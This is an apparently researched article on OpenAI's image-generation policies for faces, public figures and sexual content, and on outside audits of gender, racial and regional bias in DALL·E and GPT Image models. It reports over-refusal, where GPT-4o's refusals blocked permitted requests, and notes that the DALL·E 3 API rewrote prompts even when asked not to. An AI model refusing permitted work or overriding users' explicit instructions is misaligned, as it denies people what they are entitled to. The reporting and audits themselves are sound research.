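OpenAI changed direction on its rules for faces more than once. In June 2022, according to Gizmodo, it said it would let researchers generate realistic faces of people who don't exist. In July it began to reject uploaded images with realistic faces, as well as attempts to depict public figures such as celebrities and prominent politicians. The ban on uploads made it harder to alter a photograph of a real person, a risk OpenAI had identified in April, but the ban also stopped people from editing pictures of themselves.

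OpenAI lifted that ban on 19 September 2022. In an email, it told users that it had built new ways to detect and respond to misuse, and that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, violent and political content. The email mentioned a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL·E to help patients visualise results, and people who wanted to try out hairstyles. Users still needed the consent of anyone in a photograph they uploaded, but filters can't detect consent, so this rule depended on users' honesty. OpenAI removed the waiting list the same month, when users were creating more than 2 million images a day, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

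OpenAI kept tightening its rules on public figures until 2023. It found that more than 100,000 requests in the DALL·E 3 trial had produced about 3,500 images of public figures, including some the user hadn't named. It added refusals, blocked more names and used a classifier to check finished images. ChatGPT also replaced names with descriptions, so a prompt for LeBron James as a jockey became one for "a professional basketball player".

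OpenAI then tested the system with 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures. The share of images showing one fell from 2.5% in the early version to zero at launch. On 500 prompts from the trial that had seemed likely to produce public figures, about 0.7% still did. The system refused nearly 63% of those prompts, so refusals provided much of the protection.

OpenAI reversed the policy with GPT-4o. From March 2025, users could generate images of adult public figures who had not opted out, subject to the rules on sexual, violent and hateful images. OpenAI argued that this would allow educational, satirical and political uses. Public figures who did not want to be depicted now had to know about the system and ask to be excluded.

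OpenAI kept stronger protections for children. It blocked photorealistic images of public figures who were minors and, at launch, didn't allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children. Its classifier recognised 97% of the photographs of children in a test set, but about one in five images it labelled as photographs of children were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

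In both 2026 cards, OpenAI warned that if safeguards failed, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes (fabricated images of real people), but it gave no separate success rate for preventing them. The September card groups compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards, so readers can't tell from its figures how well OpenAI protects likenesses.

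### Explicit images

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relied less on broad filtering of the training data and more on checking the output. Ordinary prompts, including one about a person having a picnic, occasionally produced suggestive pictures. OpenAI saw this for all genders but most clearly for women, which makes it a form of stereotyping as well as a safety problem.

OpenAI used a classifier to check every finished image for sexual content. If the classifier flagged an image, the system generated it again and steered the process away from whatever had triggered the flag. At launch, 0.7% of the results from a set of prompts chosen to provoke the problem were still suggestive or close to it.

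The classifier was initially poor at spotting small details. The first version caught one of 64 difficult images (1.6%), many of which had only a small offensive area. OpenAI cleaned up the training labels and made new examples by pasting pieces of sexual images into harmless ones. It also had the classifier look at three overlapping parts of each picture. The final version caught 50 of the 64 images (78.1%).

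By 2025 OpenAI was also reporting how often its safeguards blocked acceptable requests. On 364 test conversations about erotic content, based on the work of human testers, GPT-4o's full set of safeguards avoided forbidden output 97.9% of the time but handled permitted requests correctly only 88.4% of the time. Without the chatbot's own refusals, the figures were 97.1% and 91.2%, so the refusals prevented slightly more forbidden output but had a larger effect in blocking permitted requests.

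The test for Images 2.0 covered all forbidden content together. The standard version generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break the rules, and 685 of the images were violations. The safeguards caught 658 of these, leaving 27, or 0.9% of the images generated. A version that reasoned before drawing produced violations much less often, but its safeguards caught a smaller share of them, so the final rate was nearly the same, at 0.8%.

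The September 2026 card again reports sexual content separately. Forbidden sexual images got through on 2.07% of the test prompts with Images 2.0, compared with 0.52% and 1.04% for the two new models. OpenAI noted that none of these differences was statistically significant. The percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean four forbidden images from Images 2.0, one from the first new model and two from the second.

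## What outside researchers measured, from DALL·E 2 to the models of 2026

OpenAI's 2022 examples showed that DALL·E 2's defaults were skewed, but not by how much. Outside researchers measure the skew by running audits. They write a fixed list of prompts that don't specify gender or race, generate many images for each prompt, label the perceived gender and race of the people shown, and compare each group's share with a baseline.

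### Labels and baselines

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft used both people and software to label DALL·E 2's pictures of occupations. Across occupations, the two methods' results correlated at 1.00 for gender and 0.87 for the share of white people. The images contained too few people from groups other than white and Black to test the software on those groups.

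Whether a model appears biased can depend on the baseline. About 31% of chief executives in the US are women, so a model that draws women in 31% of its pictures of chief executives matches labour statistics but falls 19 percentage points short of an even split. Image search results, another common baseline, are also skewed. Naik and Nushi cite earlier research in which women would make up about 45% of the search results for an occupation that is 50% women.

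*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) compared images from Stable Diffusion XL, which isn't an OpenAI model, with a sample of LAION-5B, a public collection of training images. About 47% of the people in 10,000 generated images of "a person" looked white, compared with 63% in the sample. By that standard, the model drew too few white people, although 47% is far above their share of the world's population. Men made up 65% of the people in the generated images and half of those in the sample.

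Comparing a model's images with labour statistics still requires choosing a job category. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, point out that about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners are women, but about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners are. A model that draws 60% women for "cleaner" therefore draws too many or too few, depending on which category is used.

### People in DALL·E 2's pictures

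Naik and Nushi used neutral prompts such as "a portrait of a nurse" and, for each prompt, kept the first 50 images that showed people. Three crowdworkers labelled each image, and a label counted if at least two of them agreed.

For "person", 70% of the people looked male and at least 70% looked white. None looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. With 50 images, the 95% margin of error for a share of 70% is

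$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{50}}\approx 0.127,$$

or about 13 points either way. The true share of men could therefore be anywhere from about 57% to 83%, so the male majority is well established but its size isn't.

The share of women in DALL·E 2's images came within five percentage points of the share in 2022 US labour statistics for only 8 of 43 occupations. With 50 images per occupation, even a perfectly accurate model would often miss that range by chance. It would fall within the range about 52% of the time for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, and more often for occupations with a less even split. Such a model should still have passed for at least about 22 of the 43 occupations, so chance doesn't explain DALL·E 2's result.

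DALL·E 2 reflected which occupations employ more women. Across occupations, the share of women in its images had a correlation of 0.84 with the share in the labour statistics. The correlation was only 0.18 for the share of white people and 0.30 for the share of Black people.

In 72% of the occupations, none of the 50 images showed a Black person. For any one occupation, this is weak evidence, since the true share could still be as high as about 6%. But Black people make up 12.6% of US workers, and a model that drew them at that rate would produce 50 images without a Black person only about once in 800 tries. Chance can't plausibly explain that result in most of the occupations. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), another comparison with the US workforce, found that 2% of the people in DALL·E 2's occupational portraits were Black.

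Some results in the audit don't fit a simple white default. Compared with labour statistics, DALL·E 2 under-represented white people by more than 50% among nurses, housekeepers, childcare workers and announcers. Three of these four are care or domestic jobs, so the model seems to have reproduced racial stereotypes about particular jobs as well as generally tending to draw white people.

Personality words also shifted the gender balance. Every image for "intelligent" and "rational" showed a man, but so did every image for "gullible". Women appeared at least as often as men for "warm", "sensitive" and "affectionate".

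In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues avoided assigning a gender or race to individual figures. They first generated 2,040 images with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that combined 17 terms for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or "person". Software sorted these images into 24 groups by visual similarity. The team then generated pictures for 146 professions and checked which group each picture resembled most.

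In the fifth of professions closest to gender balance, women made up 47% of US workers, but 6% of DALL·E 2's images fell into groups associated with the word "woman". In the professions with the most women, women made up 87% of workers, and 56% of the images fell into those groups. The image percentages are a rough measure of how many pictures showed women, because some pictures of women may resemble a group that the team didn't associate with the word. Automatic captions also suggested that DALL·E 2 underrepresented women. Of the captions that mentioned gender, about 20% mentioned women.

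The best-known number from this research is 97%. According to *See how biased AI image models are*, MIT Technology Review reported that DALL·E 2 drew white men that often for prompts like "CEO" or "director", but the paper's main text doesn't contain that figure. It does contain 97.66%, but as the share of captions from all three systems that included a gendered word. The magazine's claim is plausible on gender, since Naik and Nushi also found almost no women in DALL·E 2's images of chief executives.

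In *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), Sun, Wei and colleagues examined 15,300 DALL·E 2 images, 100 for each of 153 occupations, the largest sample for the model by number of occupations. They found too few women in male-dominated fields and too many in female-dominated ones, which fits the usual idea of stereotype amplification. Luccioni and colleagues found too few women in both kinds of field. Luccioni and colleagues' grouping method may have missed some women, but the two studies also used different prompts and measures.

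Sun and colleagues also found that women in the pictures smiled and tilted their heads downwards more often than men, especially in occupations where most workers are women. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) call differences in how groups are portrayed presentational bias, as opposed to representational bias, which concerns how often a group appears. A model could draw equal numbers of male and female managers and still show only the women smiling.

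### Testing for Western scenes

To test the default for places, Naik and Nushi generated pictures of everyday situations, such as "a wedding", first without naming a country and then with each of 12 countries added. They calculated the average position of each set of images in CLIP's numerical space and measured the distance from the default set's average to each country's. A short distance means the default pictures look like those for that country.

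For weddings, DALL·E 2's default was a distance of 0.02 from the US and 0.03 from Germany, but 0.18 from Nigeria and 0.21 from Ethiopia. Across all situations, Germany was most often the closest country, while Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were usually the farthest.

"Western" describes this pattern only roughly. The default street was closer to China (0.08) than to Germany (0.11) or the US (0.14), and the default birthday party was closer to Nigeria than to the US. DALL·E 2's defaults differed from the three poorest places more consistently than they resembled the West.

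The distance also depends on how the model draws a country named in the prompt. The Ethiopian offices DALL·E 2 drew looked poorer than those in image search results. Stereotyped images of Ethiopia would be far from the default images even if the default favoured no country, so the test can't distinguish a Western default from stereotyped images of a country.

### Why studies of DALL·E 2 disagree

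These counts for occupations conflict with *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (November 2022), in which Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues got varied pictures from DALL·E and credited OpenAI's safeguards. Their widely quoted percentages, such as 99% of software developers looking white, are for Stable Diffusion. For DALL·E, they gave examples from the first page of results, without counts.

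Those examples show stereotypes that remained after the July 2022 change. Houses next to an African man looked simpler and more worn than houses next to an American man. In images for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else. This didn't happen when the prompt said "blonde" instead of "disabled". Images for "a happy couple" always seemed to show a man and a woman.

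The disagreement over occupations may come partly from the different kinds of evidence, since a page of pictures can look varied even if 70% of the people are men. But that doesn't explain why some evidence shows varied pictures of occupations while other evidence shows almost no female chief executives or programmers.

The method of access is a more likely explanation. Naik and Nushi used OpenAI's API, which lets other software send prompts, while Bianchi and colleagues refer to a page of results, which suggests they used the website. If OpenAI applied its July 2022 technique only on the website, both findings could be correct. But none of these studies establishes that it did. Naik and Nushi don't say whether the technique was active in the API, and Luccioni and colleagues write that they could not control for hidden changes to their prompts.

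The results suggest that OpenAI's diversification method was rarely or never used in the API. OpenAI had given "CEO" as an example of a prompt it would diversify, yet Naik and Nushi found almost no women among the images of CEOs.

The results also depend on the task. For *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024), researchers had DALL·E 2 edit pictures of a humanoid robot to show a "human person" instead. The results included 739 men and 141 women, but slightly more people who looked Asian (420) than white (391).

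### DALL·E 3 and its rewritten prompts

For *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) used the API to generate 50 DALL·E 3 images for each of 30 prompts, nearly all of them occupations. Women were the majority for 28 of the prompts, including 78% of chief executives and 73% of pilots. According to the paper, women are only 5.8% of airline pilots, so the pictures of pilots were far from both the actual workforce and an even split.

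Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, used ChatGPT to generate images of different occupations in March and April 2024. Only 39 of the 311 usable images showed women. Women appeared in fewer than half of the images even for occupations in which they make up more than 90% of the Finnish workforce.

Prompt rewriting might explain such a gap between two studies of one model, which is too large to be sampling error. Hammad and Sowah could see the rewritten prompts in the API's responses, where "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. The API rewrote the prompt even when they asked it not to. But OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT to diversify the people it depicted, so rewriting doesn't explain why they were so overwhelmingly male.

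*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five models on 151 occupations in English and German. DALL·E 3 drew about equal numbers of men and women, and it was the only model to draw less than half of its faces as white in both languages (43% and 46%). The other four models, none of them from OpenAI, were Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

Klassert and colleagues also compared the gender balance in the models' images with German employment statistics for broad occupational sectors. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller share of men than in the statistics. A model can therefore draw more men than women and still overrepresent women relative to the German workforce.

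Most of these audits use images of one person at a time, which can hide a bias. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) found that DALL·E 3 had a much stronger gender bias for jobs stereotyped as male when the prompt asked for two people instead of one.

### Asking for diversity

Users can also ask for varied people in their prompts. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models and five occupations. The researchers generated ten images from a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten from a version that asked for diversity.

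The racial mix in DALL·E 3's pictures changed little except for chief executives, who went from 80% Asian and 10% white to 40% of each. The model's starting point was unusual, since Asian people made up 60% to 100% of the pictures for every occupation. The share of women among its chief executives rose from 70% to 100%, but with ten images per prompt, that is a difference of three pictures. A gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the wording had no effect.

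A request for diversity often made models overcorrect, replacing one uniform set of pictures with another. Grok-2 Image, from Elon Musk's company xAI, went from showing all chief executives and software engineers as men to showing them all as women, a change far too large to be chance. White people disappeared from its pictures of nurses, teachers and software engineers. Google's Imagen 4 went from showing only white chief executives to showing none.

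### OpenAI's newer models

The 2026 audits cover two of OpenAI's GPT Image models but not ChatGPT Images 2.0 or 2.5. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) compared the versions of GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image available in late January. Each model produced 400 photorealistic images for each of four neutral prompts, 3,200 in total. Software then labelled the faces.

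More than 96% of the people looked white, including 96.9% for GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI had reported 67% for GPT-4o with a different set of prompts. On gender, the two models had opposite defaults. GPT Image 1.5 drew 70.6% men, while Gemini drew 93.7% women. The share of men also depended on the wording:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
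| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

GPT Image 1.5's overall share of men was 70.6%, with a sampling error of about two points at 1,600 images per model. The prompts' wording matters much more, since the average would be 85% without "someone". The 70.6% therefore describes these four prompts and not a fixed property of the model.

The white default is more stable, since it appeared with every wording. It also looks stronger than the one Naik and Nushi found in DALL·E 2, but the prompts and labelling methods differed too much for a precise comparison.

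Gupta and Brown asked whether newer models are less stereotyped. Their main test covered four generations of Stable Diffusion, with 100 images per occupation from each model, for 20 occupations. The share of men was about 77% for versions 1.5 and 2.1, rose to 81% for XL and fell to 70% for version 3 Medium. Across all four, men made up 57.6% of the people in pictures of jobs that women have historically dominated.

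The side test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was small, with 20 images for each of five occupations. The model drew men in 100% of its pictures of construction workers, 80% of programmers, 70% of firefighters, 65% of cleaners and 35% of nurses. The margin of error for most of these figures is around 20 points. The average across the five occupations was 70%, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion models.

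That comparison probably makes GPT-image-1 look better than it should. Gupta and Brown picked the five occupations because the Stable Diffusion models had stereotyped them most. A model with equally strong stereotypes about other occupations would look better on these five.
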